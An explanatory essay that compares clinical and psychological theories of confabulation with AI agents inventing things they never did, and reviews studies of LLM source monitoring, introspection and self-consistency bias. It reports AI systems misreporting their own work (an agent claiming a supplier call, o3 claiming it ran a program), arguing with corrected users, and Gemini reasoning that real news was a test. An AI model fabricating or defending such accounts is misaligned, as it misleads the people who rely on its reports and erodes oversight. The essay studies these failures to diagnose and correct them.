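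In the experiment that best supports the theory, Dalla Barba's group showed people some items once and others four times, then tested their memory. Confabulating patients tended to treat the repeated items as if they had seen them only once. Patients with memory loss who did not confabulate did not make this mistake. A single case supports the other half of the theory. *Distorted Temporal Consciousness and Preserved Knowing Consciousness in Confabulation* (La Corte, George and colleagues, 2011) describes a patient, TA, who confabulated about his own past, present and future but answered normally about impersonal matters, including what the world might be like in the future.

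A.R. fits less well, because only two of her five confabulations in the interview could count as habits, and two concerned general knowledge. Schnider complained in 2013 that supporters of temporal theories had never proposed an experiment to test them. Two years later, Dalla Barba and La Corte listed four findings that would refute their own, including a patient who confabulates despite having lost both hippocampi.

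Of the theories so far, this one best describes what agents invent. Buyers often phone suppliers about late shipments, so an agent that has no record of Monday but says "I spoke to the supplier on Monday" is attaching a date to a routine event. It can do this without any awareness of time. But the theory doesn't explain why Claudius became hostile toward Andon Labs when corrected.

### Models that disputed the date

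Dalla Barba's battery also tests whether patients know where they are in time, and models have publicly made mistakes about this. These errors are about the present, so they are not strictly false memories, but a theory of distorted time should help explain them.

The best-known early case is from February 2023, a week after Microsoft announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine. *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) describes screenshots in which a user asked when the new *Avatar* film was showing. Bing replied that the film was not out yet. It correctly gave the current date as 12 February 2023, but said this was before the film's release date of 16 December 2022. It then said it was "very confident" that the year was 2022. When the user cited the calendar on a phone, Bing suggested that the phone was faulty or had the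 wrong settings. It ended by telling the user to apologise. The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* adds that the chatbot gave the correct date to anyone who asked directly.

Bing had already stated the right date, so missing information can't explain this. The chatbot might have failed to filter out an outdated sense of the present, or it might have made a mistake in comparing two dates and then defended it.

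Google's Gemini 3 is a clearer example. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had access to it a day before its release in November 2025. Its training data ended in 2024, and it refused to accept that the year was 2025. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results, but Gemini accused him of uploading AI-generated fakes and listed the "dead giveaways" in the images. Karpathy then realised that he had not switched on its search tool. Once he did, Gemini looked up the news itself, accepted the date and apologised.

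Later reports suggest that a model with a search tool can still treat real events as fictional. In February 2026, the blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* quoted hidden reasoning in which Gemini 3.0 Pro, given search results and the current date, described real news as simulated or as part of a test of how it handled "future" information. Its visible answers were nearly always reasonable. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a forum post, describes the model editing a nonfiction newsletter while its reasoning treated 2025 as fiction.

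Gemini 2.5, an older model, apologised for a mistake without correcting it. In the forum post *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user noticed that the model had blamed dates in 2025 on a faulty clock in the user's computer. When the user questioned this, the model apologised for a "complete error" and then said that 3 April 2025 was only about a year away.

Missing information explains why these models default to 2024 as the current year, but not why Gemini 3 rejected the articles that Karpathy supplied. A model always runs after its training data ends, so news from a later year is to be expected. Treating such news as fake reflects a mistake in reasoning as well as a lack of knowledge.

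The theory of a failed reality filter fits somewhat better, because the models held to an outdated belief about the date despite evidence against it. But patients who confuse reality usually do so for weeks or months, while Gemini 3 changed its answer as soon as it could search. Schnider's patients also act on their confusion, whereas the models in the 2026 reports behaved roughly as if they knew the date and made errors mainly in their reasoning. The models may instead have treated the situation as a test. Developers do put models through fictional scenarios, so that interpretation has some basis, even if it was wrong in these cases.

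The temporal theory fits this behaviour poorly on the whole. TA was confused about his own life but sound on impersonal facts, whereas Gemini's reasoning included doubts about impersonal facts, such as who the vice president was. The mismatch is not complete, because Dalla Barba's scheme counts the year as personal orientation. All of these reports come from individual users, and without a controlled comparison nobody can say how common the behaviour is.

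### A feeling of rightness

Morris Moscovitch and Asaf Gilboa, among others, explain confabulation as a failure of strategic retrieval. To remember something, people often have to search, reject what doesn't fit, and search again. Confabulating patients instead accept the first idea that a question brings to mind as a memory. Part of the cause may be the "feeling of rightness", an early, unconscious sense that a memory is correct, which in these patients comes with false memories too. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of studies of brain-damaged patients, links the problem to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which overlaps with the region in Schnider's theory.

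Gilboa's group supported the theory with a task in which people had to tell apart items that were very similar, so that an approximate match felt right but was wrong. Confabulating patients failed it. They also failed Schnider's picture task, so the two theories are hard to separate in patients. Schnider's group found that the two tasks produce different brain signals in healthy people, which suggests two processes that the same injury can damage. (Source monitoring theory, in which people misjudge where a memory came from, belongs to the same family.)

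Dalla Barba and La Corte object that theories of this kind put a little person inside the brain, who inspects memories and passes on only the true ones. The objection is weaker against a theory that explains how the checking works, and Triviño and colleagues come close to explaining it. They suggest that the brain starts checking when two candidate memories compete and neither clearly wins. In confabulating patients, one candidate wins too early, so the check never starts, even though the ability to check may be intact.

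This theory is probably the most useful clinical theory for agents. An agent may have a tool that searches the event log and still report the Monday call without using it, because nothing about the sentence marks it as doubtful. The theory can apply whether or not a model has any feeling of rightness, because it is enough that a false report comes out as fluently as a true one and does not trigger a search.

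The theory works less well once somebody has objected, because the context then contains two competing accounts, and that conflict should start the check. When HW's examiner pointed out a conflict, HW invented an adoption. o3 was in a similar position, although it had no tool to check with. In such cases, something else must keep the original claim in place or make an explanation easier to produce than a search.

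### A treatment that worked

Triviño and colleagues based a treatment partly on these theories and tried it on 20 patients at a hospital in Granada, Spain. Most had suffered strokes or head injuries, and all had been confabulating for at least three months. Ten started treatment immediately, and the other ten spent three weeks on a waiting list as a control group. Assignment was sequential at first and later depended on whether a patient lived in the city, so it was not random.

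Treatment took nine sessions over three weeks. In each session, a patient learned 12 items, such as pictures, words, news stories or photographs from their own life. The patient tried to recall them straight away and again after ten minutes. For each item, the therapist also asked whether the patient had seen, heard or imagined it, and whether it had come from the therapist or the patient. The therapist then pointed out every error and showed the original item again to leave no doubt. Patients also heard this advice: "If you do not remember, not answering is better than guessing."

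To measure the effect, the researchers gave both groups three test sessions without feedback before and after the three weeks. The test items differed from those in the treatment sessions.

| Average per patient | Treated: before | Treated: after | Waiting: before | Waiting: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
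| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |
| Confabulations as a share of confabulations and non-answers | 53% | 27% | 50% | 65% |

The last row, calculated from the averages above it, shows how often patients confabulated instead of giving no answer. Treated patients' confabulations fell by about 22 and their correct answers rose by about 21, so the improvement did not come from staying silent more often. They seem to have become better at telling true memories from false ones, and they also became better at saying where each item had come from.

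Five patients from the waiting list later had the treatment, and their confabulations fell too, to an average of 11. All 20 patients had acted on their confabulations at the start. Of the 15 who were treated, two still did so afterwards, but only occasionally. Relatives also reported fewer arguments.

Triviño and colleagues take the rise in the waiting group as a sign that leaving patients to confabulate makes them confabulate more. That may be right, but the tests before and after used the same items. The items may have seemed vaguely familiar the second time, and that alone may have made patients readier to answer.

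The trial has other weaknesses. The therapist knew which group each patient was in, and the control group received no alternative treatment, so some of the benefit could have come from attention and practice. In the very small follow-up, three treated patients averaged 14.7 confabulations after three months, with wide differences between them. One patient had none after nine months. The claim that the effect lasts beyond a year is based on one other patient, who had six confabulations after 18 months.

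Even so, a drop from 30 to 8 is very large, and families had been correcting these patients for months without success. Triviño and colleagues suggest that relatives can rarely produce definitive evidence, and that patients may trust a therapist's authority more. They add that inconsistent confrontation can even increase confabulation. Karpathy's argument with Gemini was similar in one respect, since the model rejected the news from him but accepted the same news from its own search tool.

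The trial suggests that "No, you didn't" is a poor correction on its own, and that a manager should also show the agent Monday's call list and correct every false memory, however small, instead of only those that cause trouble. But the treatment combined evidence, repetition, practice at naming sources and advice about guessing, and nobody tested these separately. Repetition is the hardest to carry over to an agent, because the patients learned over nine sessions, while an agent's weights normally stay the same between conversations. Any lasting lesson would have to come from further training or a note in the memory store. The trial also included no false corrections, so it can't show whether patients who learned to trust the therapist would have given up true memories if the therapist had contradicted them.

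### Where the comparison breaks down

Clinical theories attribute confabulation to an injury in a system that works in other people. An agent that invents a phone call has no injury, and the same weights may produce a true report an hour later. Theories that depend on a damaged brain region therefore apply to agents only as descriptions of a function that some part of the system must perform, such as separating old material from current material. But researchers can delete one tool result, rerun the same model from the same point, and see whether the false memory appears, which neurologists can't do with patients.

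Patients also have a past to draw on. Schnider describes a psychiatrist who imagined psychiatric patients and a young lawyer who searched the hospital for her court files. Claudius, by contrast, had no real house visit to misremember. An agent's routines come mostly from other people's writing, so the idea that confabulations are real memories displaced in time mostly doesn't apply. It could apply to an agent with a long-lived memory store, which might mistake a record of a real call in March for a call on Monday.

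The most important difference between a patient and an agent is that an event log can record every call and message an agent makes. Nobody has a full record of a patient's life, so the Granada therapists had to create small pieces of the past that they could check, 12 items at a time. An agent that can't see its log is a little like a patient with memory loss. But if the call list is in its context window and it still insists that it phoned the supplier, no memory is missing or misplaced, and the explanation must be how the model weighs that list against its own earlier sentence.

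## Do agents mistake their own words for what they were told?

An agent that can see both Monday's call list and its own sentence about a call might trust the sentence because it mistakes its own words for something it learned. Psychologists call this a source monitoring error and have studied it in healthy people for more than forty years. Unlike the clinical theories, source monitoring theory doesn't start from a brain injury, which removes one obstacle to applying it to agents.

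### How people judge where a memory came from

Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed a theory of reality monitoring in 1981 to explain how people tell what they perceived from what they imagined. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) extended the theory to all judgements about where a memory came from, including those made by eyewitnesses and by people who mistake fiction for fact.

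Its central claim is that a memory doesn't include a record of where it came from, so the person has to infer the source. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) lists the evidence people use: time and place, sensory detail, meaning and emotion, and traces of mental work such as reasoning. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures will probably decide it came from the radio.

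Memories of real events tend to have more sensory detail and context than memories of one's own thoughts, dreams and plans, which tend to have more traces of mental work, according to *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring*. People may judge a memory's origin by weighing these features together or by comparing the memory with others whose origin they know.

These are only averages, so people make mistakes. A buyer who planned a phone call carefully, picturing the desk and rehearsing the greeting, may later have a memory as detailed as that of a real call. But a buyer who invented the call to satisfy a manager may remember the effort of inventing it, and so realize the call wasn't real. The theory therefore gives reasons both for and against expecting people to believe their own inventions.

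### Witnesses who had to invent an answer

Jennifer Ackil and Maria Zaragoza ran the first experiment of this kind in 1998. As *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects*, a 2023 review, describes it, the procedure went like this:

1. Children and adults watched a clip from a film.
2. An interviewer asked them about it. Some questions concerned things that were not in the clip, such as what someone had stolen when nobody had stolen anything.
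3. One group had to answer every question and guess when they didn't know. The other group answered only when they were sure.
4. A week later, the researchers asked everyone which details they had talked about in the interview and which they had seen in the clip.

People who had been made to guess in an interview later claimed to have seen some of the details they had made up. Psychologists call this the forced confabulation effect, although the participants knew during the interview that they were inventing their answers. "Forced fabrication" is a better name for that stage, and only the later false memory counts as confabulation.

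The interviewer's reaction also affects false memories. In *Interviewing Witnesses* (Zaragoza and colleagues, 2001), an interviewer told participants that some of their invented answers were correct and responded to others with a neutral "O.K." A week later, participants had more false memories of the confirmed answers. *Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of such experiments, reports that they were also more confident in them. A manager who answers an agent's false report with "Great, thanks for calling them" gives the same kind of confirmation.

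Quin Chrobak and Zaragoza extended the method from details to whole events. Their participants watched a film in which a camp counsellor loses her balance, falls and knocks food off a table. The interviewer told some of them, falsely, that a prank had caused the fall, and made them describe the prank and say who was behind it. The researchers tested participants a week later, warning them that the interview had included questions about things not in the film, and found no clear effect. Eight weeks after the interview, participants did report the invented prank, including some who had rejected it at one week. Chrobak and Zaragoza later proposed that an invention is more likely to become a false memory if it explains something the person really saw. The prank explained the fall, just as the purchasing agent's invented call explains where the Friday shipping date came from.

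Tests of agents could miss a delayed effect like this if they end too early, since a participant who rejected the prank after one week would have passed a test that ended then.

Riesthuis and colleagues pooled 25 comparisons from 12 studies and found an average effect of g = 0.61, where g is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the forced group has about a 67% chance of reporting more invented details than a randomly chosen person from the control group. But the results varied so much that the predicted effect in a new study ranges from −0.84 to 2.05, which makes the average a poor guide to any particular interview.

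The average also combines two kinds of comparison. Sixteen of the 25 compared forced inventions with a control condition and showed a large effect of 0.87. The other nine compared people who had to invent an answer with people who could have said "I don't know" but invented one anyway. The effect there was −0.36, meaning that people who invented voluntarily were more likely to keep their inventions. The meta-analysis also found no reliable effect in studies comparing separate groups of people. That result is harder to interpret because half of those comparisons used people who invented voluntarily, so they didn't test forced invention against honesty.

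The questions themselves may also mislead. For example, asking what the thief took implies that there was a thief. This matters most in studies that compared a person's own inventions with false details the interviewer had never mentioned, because the person had heard misleading questions only about the inventions. Comparisons within the same person gave the largest effect, 1.12, and some of that may come from the interviewer's questions.

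Agents are more like the people who volunteered an answer than the people who had to guess. Nobody made the purchasing agent report a call, and it could have written that it had not phoned yet. But people may volunteer mainly answers that already seem right to them. That would explain why they keep those answers, even if volunteering itself does not strengthen a false memory.

### People who lied for two weeks

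If inventing an event is enough to make people believe it happened, actors and liars should be especially vulnerable. Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Adopting a fictitious autobiography*, at Maastricht University with 79 people. Forty played Robin Miller, a business student who hoped to open a bakery in Paris. They practised acting techniques every day for a week and kept a journal. After a week's break, they tried to convince an interviewer that they were Robin. The other 39 wrote and talked about their own childhoods.

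Participants rated how likely it was that three childhood events had happened to them, on a scale from 1 (definitely happened) to 8 (definitely did not happen). The events were getting stuck in a tree, baking their own birthday cake and helping to make cupcakes for a school sale. Robin's story included or suggested all three.

| Average rating | Before | After the interview, actors answering as Robin | Soon afterwards, answering as themselves | About a year later |
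|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 5.73 | 3.61 | 5.82 | 5.64 |
| Control group | 5.93 | 5.54 | 5.61 | 5.65 |

The actors' ratings changed while they were in character and went back as soon as they answered for themselves, with no sign that two weeks of pretending had changed what they believed. However, only 40 people took part in the final test, so it could have missed a small effect. The researchers also told the actors to lie explicitly about only one of the three events, the tree.

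Riesthuis and colleagues suggest that such an elaborate lie leaves a clear memory of lying, which helps people recognise the story as false. Similarly, in Danielle Polage's earlier studies, people who tried to convince others of events that never happened to them usually came to believe in those events less, though between 10% and 16% came to believe in them more.

The explanation is plausible, but Riesthuis and colleagues had used the same theory to predict the opposite result. They expected weeks of acting to add vivid detail to the false events and make them seem real. When that did not happen, they argued that the memory of lying had outweighed the effect of the detail. Because the theory can explain either outcome, it is not much use for predicting what an agent will do unless someone separately measures how vivid the invention is and how well the person remembers inventing it.

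The two groups of experiments may have had different results because the actors could more easily keep track of what they had invented. They could remember everything they had said about Robin as made up, whereas witnesses in the film studies had a few guesses scattered among many real memories of the same clip. If so, inventing details is less likely to create false memories when people clearly remember having invented them.

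### Removing an implanted memory

Researchers can also give people false memories. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, a review of studies that do this, describes the usual method. A parent confirms that an event, such as a hot-air balloon ride, never happened to their child. The experimenter then tells the child, now an adult, that the parent remembers it, and asks for details over two or three sessions. Some studies add a doctored photograph.

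Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues (2021), in *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed*, implanted false childhood memories over several interviews and also asked about events that had really happened. They then tried to reverse the false memories with two kinds of reminder, neither of which identified the false events. The first was that a memory may come from a family story or a photograph rather than the event itself. The second was that repeated requests to remember something can create a false memory.

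The number of false memories fell sharply, while most of the true ones survived. This is stronger evidence than the Granada trial offered that the reminder didn't simply make people doubt everything, which would have reduced both. Participants could apparently use the reminder to reconsider each memory and tell many of the false ones from the true ones.

The equivalent for the purchasing agent would be to ask what its report of the call is based on, instead of telling it that it never called. An honest agent would answer that the report is based only on its own earlier message. The method can work only if the agent can tell its own words from other people's, and there is now a direct test of that.

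### Six models and a list of word pairs

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapts a task that psychologists use with people. The model is given a pair of words and copies the second, or comes up with one if the second is blank. Later it must say whether the second word was supplied or its own, and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

They tested six models that anyone can download: Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, the larger Llama 4, and four versions of Google's Gemma 3. The Gemma models came in two sizes, each with a standard version and one trained to run in compressed form.

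In the first experiment, the model judged whether each word was its own or supplied by the user, either in the same reply or a couple of turns later. Every model recognised all its own words, but it could still check whether the user's message contained a word or a blank. A model that answered "my own" every time would also score 100% on its own words, so the score means little without the results for supplied words.

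Accuracy on supplied words varied. Llama 3.3 correctly identified 94% of them as supplied when it did everything in one reply and 100% when the steps came in separate turns. The smaller standard Gemma correctly identified only 48% in separate turns, so it claimed about half of them as its own.

Some of the errors happened before the model judged where a word came from. When the smaller Gemma had to do everything in one reply, it failed to copy the supplied word 63% of the time. Ranjan and colleagues call this a "reading hallucination". It makes the later question about the word's source almost meaningless, because the model wrote a different word from the one it was given. An agent could make the same mistake with an email in which a supplier writes "Thursday" and the agent notes "Friday". The agent may then sincerely say that the supplier told it Friday, naming the right source but the wrong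 day.

### What happened after a delay

The second experiment resembles an agent's situation more closely. The model first worked through 10 or 20 pairs, half supplied and half its own. It then saw only the first word of each pair and had to say where the second word had come from. Ranjan and colleagues ran each model 200 times in each condition, which produced 72,000 judgements. In half the runs, the models got feedback on their previous answer.

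Without feedback, the models correctly identified the source of 76% of the words the user supplied but only 38% of their own. They attributed most of their own words to the user. The difference in accuracy alone doesn't show that models recognise what they were told and forget what they said, because the results look different when grouped by the answer the models gave.

| | Own words called "supplied" | Supplied words called "supplied" | Difference |
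|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 61.5% | 76.3% | 14.8 points |
| With feedback | 43.3% | 56.5% | 13.2 points |

Without feedback, the models mostly answered "supplied" even when that was wrong, and only slightly more often when it was right. An agent that withdraws nearly every claim when challenged has the same problem, because its response barely depends on whether the claim is true.

Psychologists separate a person's ability to tell two things apart from a general preference for one answer with a measure called d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

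d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of its own words that the model correctly called its own, and F is the share of supplied words that it wrongly called its own. The function z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. If the model calls both kinds of word its own equally often, d′ is zero, however well it scores on one kind. A d′ of 2 means that a model with no preference for either answer would be right about 84% of the time.

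Without feedback, most of the models had a d′ close to zero, meaning they could barely tell their own words from the user's. The exception was Llama 3.3, with a d′ of 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20. The compressed version of the larger Gemma showed an extreme bias toward attributing words to the user, without being able to tell the two sources apart. In 376 of its 400 runs without feedback, it attributed every one of its own words to the user.

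Ranjan and colleagues take the higher score for supplied words as support for Johnson and Raye's theory, because supplied items should have richer perceptual and contextual features. That interpretation seems too generous, since models using such features should have been able to tell the two kinds of word apart, and most could not. A general tendency to answer "supplied" explains the same scores more simply. The researchers varied the order of the options and accuracy did not change, so this tendency was not just a habit of choosing the first option.

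People doing similar tasks also tend to mistake imagined words for supplied ones, but they do much better than chance. The comparison is loose because the studies differ in design. The models also had an advantage because their earlier turns stayed in the conversation, where they could find the pair and check whether the user left a blank, while people in memory experiments can't look back at the list.

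Two features of the experiment may have made the task unnecessarily hard. The researchers kept the default context length limit in the software that ran the models. If that limit was too short for some runs, those models may have lost the early pairs, and failing to remember missing text is not a source monitoring error. The test instructions were also awkward, because the model had to "judge the nature of generation" of a word it could no longer see in the question. Llama 3.3 managed the task, so it was possible, but some of the weaker models may have misunderstood it.

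### Feedback and confidence

With feedback, accuracy on the models' own words rose from 38% to 57%, but accuracy on supplied words fell from 76% to 57%, so the average hardly changed. Feedback seems mainly to have taught the models to answer "supplied" less often, although Ranjan and colleagues interpret the result as more than a change in which answer the models preferred.

The models' scores varied widely around these averages. After 10 pairs with feedback, Llama 3.3 improved slightly, to a d′ of 2.3. The smaller standard Gemma fell to about −0.95, which means that it systematically gave the wrong answer. It must have retained some information about the source, because a model with none would score about zero. The format of the feedback may partly explain Gemma's score, because each verdict arrived in the same message as the next question and the model could have applied it to the wrong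 word.

Feedback also raised the odds that a model would fail to copy a supplied word, by a factor of about 3.7 in the shorter runs and by more in the longer ones. Frequent correction can evidently add mistakes as well as remove them, at least in models like these.

The models' confidence was almost no help in finding their errors. In the delayed test without feedback, the average model was only 0.06 points more confident when right than when wrong, on the six-point scale. With feedback, it was 0.06 points less confident when right. Confidence depended far more on which model was answering than on whether the answer was correct.

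Llama 3.3 identified sources most accurately when it received feedback after 10 pairs, but its confidence ratings were then worse than chance at distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones. If one correct and one wrong answer were picked at random, the correct one would have the higher rating only about 34% of the time, counting ties as half. This was partly because the model's confidence differed between the two kinds of word. Among supplied words alone, feedback brought its confidence closer to its accuracy.

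A manager should therefore put little weight on an agent's claim to be certain that the supplier told it something. Asking the agent how sure it is may provide no further evidence.

It is unclear how far these results apply to current agents. All six models date from spring 2025 or earlier and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Ranjan and colleagues note that the largest, Llama 4, did no better than some smaller ones. They suggest that performance depends on how much of the network is active at once, since Llama 4 uses only part of its network for each word. This is a guess, because they tested only six models from two families. A single word is also much simpler than a phone call, which has a time, a purpose and consequences, and should leave a tool result behind. These extra clues could make an agent's task easier or just give it more material for a convincing story.

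### Did the model mean to say it?

In Ranjan's task, a model has to say who produced a word. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic asked whether a model can tell if it intended to produce a word.

The experiment used prefilling, in which a developer writes the beginning of a chat model's reply. In one example, a Claude model had to name a word that a sentence about a crooked picture on a wall brought to mind, and Lindsey prefilled the unrelated word "bread". When the user asked on the next turn whether the model had meant to say that, it typically answered that it was an accident and offered a more sensible word.

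The model could do this just by reading the text, since "bread" plainly doesn't fit the sentence. So Lindsey repeated the test with the same text, but added a pattern of activity that represents bread to the model's activity at a point before the reply. The model now often accepted "bread" as its own choice and made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word didn't have this effect.

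The model's judgment therefore depended on some internal trace of what it had been about to output, as well as on whether the word made sense. Lindsey could make that judgment wrong by planting a false trace. Of the models he tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best, but he describes these abilities as unreliable and dependent on context.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the human theory. The internal trace resembles the record of mental work that people use to recognise their own thoughts. The invented reason also looks much like confabulation, and here the experimenter knew exactly why it was wrong.

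Even if the purchasing agent could always tell whether it had meant to write something, that wouldn't solve its problem. It may have fully intended to write "I spoke to the supplier on Monday," and could truthfully say so if asked, but the manager needs to know whether it made the call.

### What carries over to an agent

The human theory assumes that memories have no source labels, but text in a context window usually does. The software marks each message as coming from the user, the model or a tool, so an agent can often find out who wrote a sentence by reading the marker. An agent should therefore be better at source monitoring than a person. The poor results in the delayed word test show only that an agent can have a label and fail to use it.

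But role markers show who said something, not what they based it on. Suppose the purchasing agent writes, "I called the supplier on Monday and emailed them on Tuesday," but it only sent the email. The same marker covers both claims and correctly identifies the agent as their author. To tell which claim is true, the agent has to look for a tool result that matches each one. A model could score 100% on Ranjan's task and still fail to do this.

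A marker can also mislead an agent about where text came from. When an agent opens its own notes file, the software may return the contents as a tool result, just as it would a web page or a call list, so a sentence the agent made up last week looks like something it has just observed. Claudius could have reread its invented security meeting this way. Summaries can also remove the marker altogether.

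The clues people use to tell real memories from imagined ones are less useful to a language model. Detail is some evidence that a person really saw something, because imagined events tend to be vaguer, but a model can produce detail for invented events too. o3's invented program output included performance figures, just as real output might. Traces of mental work are more promising. Hidden reasoning such as "no call yet, will try later" would show that the output was invented, much as a person might remember having lied, but only if the software keeps the reasoning and the model consults it.

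Some published cases look like source errors. When Claude Opus 5 attributed its own text to the user, it made the same mistake as most of Ranjan's models after a delay. The developer's agent made the opposite mistake when it treated a refusal written by software as its own. If those two user reports are accurate, confusion over who produced the text is the most direct explanation of each.

The main cases of defending a false memory fit less well. o3 said that it had run the program itself, not that the user had told it about the run, so its mistake was about what had happened rather than who had said it. It may still have made a reality monitoring error in a broader sense, by treating output it had written as output it had received. We can't tell from the conversation, because a model that knew it had run nothing could have said the same thing.

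Source monitoring theory describes well what an agent needs to check, and it plausibly explains some fabricated or adopted memories. It explains entrenchment less well. Once a manager has pointed to the empty call list and the agent has acknowledged that its own message is the only record of the call, the source is no longer in doubt. If the agent still defends the call, it may simply be giving its own answer more weight than the evidence against it.

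## Why does a model stand by its own earlier statement?

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues at Google DeepMind and University College London tested whether a model gives an answer extra weight just because the answer is its own. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), they asked a model the same question twice and varied whether it could see its first answer the second time. They published a version of the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

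### The same question, asked twice

Most of the runs used Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, and questions about the latitudes of cities. Each trial went like this:

1. The model chooses between two latitudes for a city. The researchers work out its confidence from the scores it gives the two options before it picks one.
2. In the second prompt, the researchers either leave the first answer visible or replace it with "xx".
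3. The prompt also passes on advice from another model and states how accurate that model is, from 50% (no better than chance) to 100%. The advice supports the first answer, opposes it or is blank. There was no other model, and the researchers wrote the advice themselves.
4. The model gives its final answer.

This is hard to do with people, who can't be made to forget their first answer.

Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice opposed its first answer, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%, respectively. When the first answer was visible and no advice opposed it, Gemma never changed its answer.

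A model's tendency to stand by its earlier statement is partly harmless. A model picks its words partly at random, so when two answers are about equally likely, it may give a different one the second time. Seeing its first answer removes that noise. But seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though Gemma had no new information about the city.

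In another version, the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model of similar size, and the effect disappeared. The model changed the answer 31.3% of the time when the answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible.

A careful reasoner would do roughly the opposite and give more weight to another model's answer than to its own earlier one. A model's earlier answer comes from the same knowledge it is about to use again, so it adds almost no evidence, while another model might know something different. However, the new prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which may have made its answer easier to dismiss and slightly weakens the comparison.

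Kumaran and colleagues also ruled out two simpler explanations. The first is that the model copies its earlier answer, in which case it would copy a wrong one too. They asked the model which of two numbers was even and replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible. The second is that models favour text in the context window over knowledge in their weights. To test this, they invented cities and listed 400 of their latitudes in the prompt, so that the model's knowledge of them also came from the context window. The model still changed its answer less often when it could see its first answer (17.2%) than when it could not (33.2%).

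These two results have different implications for the purchasing agent. The even-number test suggests that an agent will usually drop a claim when the text itself plainly shows it is false. The test with invented cities suggests that putting the evidence in the context window isn't always enough, and a call list in a long log may be more like a table of 400 cities than a pair of numbers. But none of the city questions are about the model's own actions, so applying these results to false memories requires a further inference.

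In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models for a similar bias, using memory and evaluation tasks adapted from research on people. They found that models may credit or rate options in ways that favour their own first choice.

### Stubborn and easily swayed

The second finding of Kumaran and colleagues seems to contradict the first. Their models gave opposing advice far too much weight.

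They measured this against an ideal observer, a calculation of how much the advice should change the model's confidence. Suppose a model is 75% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The odds in favour of the answer start at 3 to 1. Dividing them by the adviser's odds of being right, 70 to 30, gives 9 to 7, or about 56%. By this calculation, the model should become much less confident but keep its answer.

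When Gemma could not see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it only 1.1 times as far. When Gemma was less than 77% confident, it gave up its answer more than half the time if opposed by an adviser that the prompt described as no more accurate than a coin toss.

A rough calculation with these averages shows how one model can be both stubborn and easily swayed. In the example above, confidence should fall 19 points, from 75% to 56%. When the answer is hidden, confidence falls 2.58 times as far, to about 27%, and the model switches. When the answer is visible, opposing advice has about twice its proper effect, which alone would lower the model's confidence to 37%, but seeing its own answer adds back about 21 points. These two errors nearly cancel, so the model ends at 58%, close to the ideal 56%, and keeps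 its answer.

They don't cancel in every model. The table shows how often four models changed their answer after opposing advice.

| Model | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% |

GPT-4o changed only 0.7% of its visible answers when the advice was blank, but it changed its answer after most opposing advice, whether or not that answer was visible. A user who disagreed would therefore be much more likely to get a different answer than one who only asked it to reconsider.

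The opposing advice was also mostly wrong, because it contradicted whatever the model had answered and Gemma's first answers were right about three-quarters of the time. The 85% rate therefore largely reflects Gemma giving up correct answers, and standing by a visible answer sometimes protected it from bad advice. Removing the bias towards its own statements without also fixing the overreaction to opposing advice could make an agent worse, because it would then delete records of real phone calls whenever a manager forgot the calls.

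All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and nobody seems to have published the same test on a 2026 model. The task would be cheap to repeat, although the confidence measurements need access to a model's internal scores, which companies often withhold. (o1-preview's were unavailable for this reason.)

### How one error makes the next more likely

A model can end up defending a false claim for reasons other than attachment to its own answers. Shkolnikov (2026) points out in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that the software may pick each word partly at random, and that each word then becomes part of the text the model continues from.

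A sentence the model picks by chance can therefore become a fixed premise for what it writes next. Suppose that on Tuesday the purchasing agent has a 10% chance of writing "I spoke to the supplier" and a 90% chance of writing "I haven't called yet". If the software picks the unlikely sentence, every later word depends on text in which the call took place. "They expect to ship on Friday" is then a much more natural continuation than "That isn't true". The agent can support the claim without any motive to do so, just by continuing the text sensibly.

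Muru Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 and called it snowballing. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions such as whether a number was prime. The models often gave a wrong answer immediately and then justified it with a false statement, for example by listing factors the number did not have. When asked about those statements separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models had the knowledge to avoid the false statements, but their first answer had made those statements more likely.

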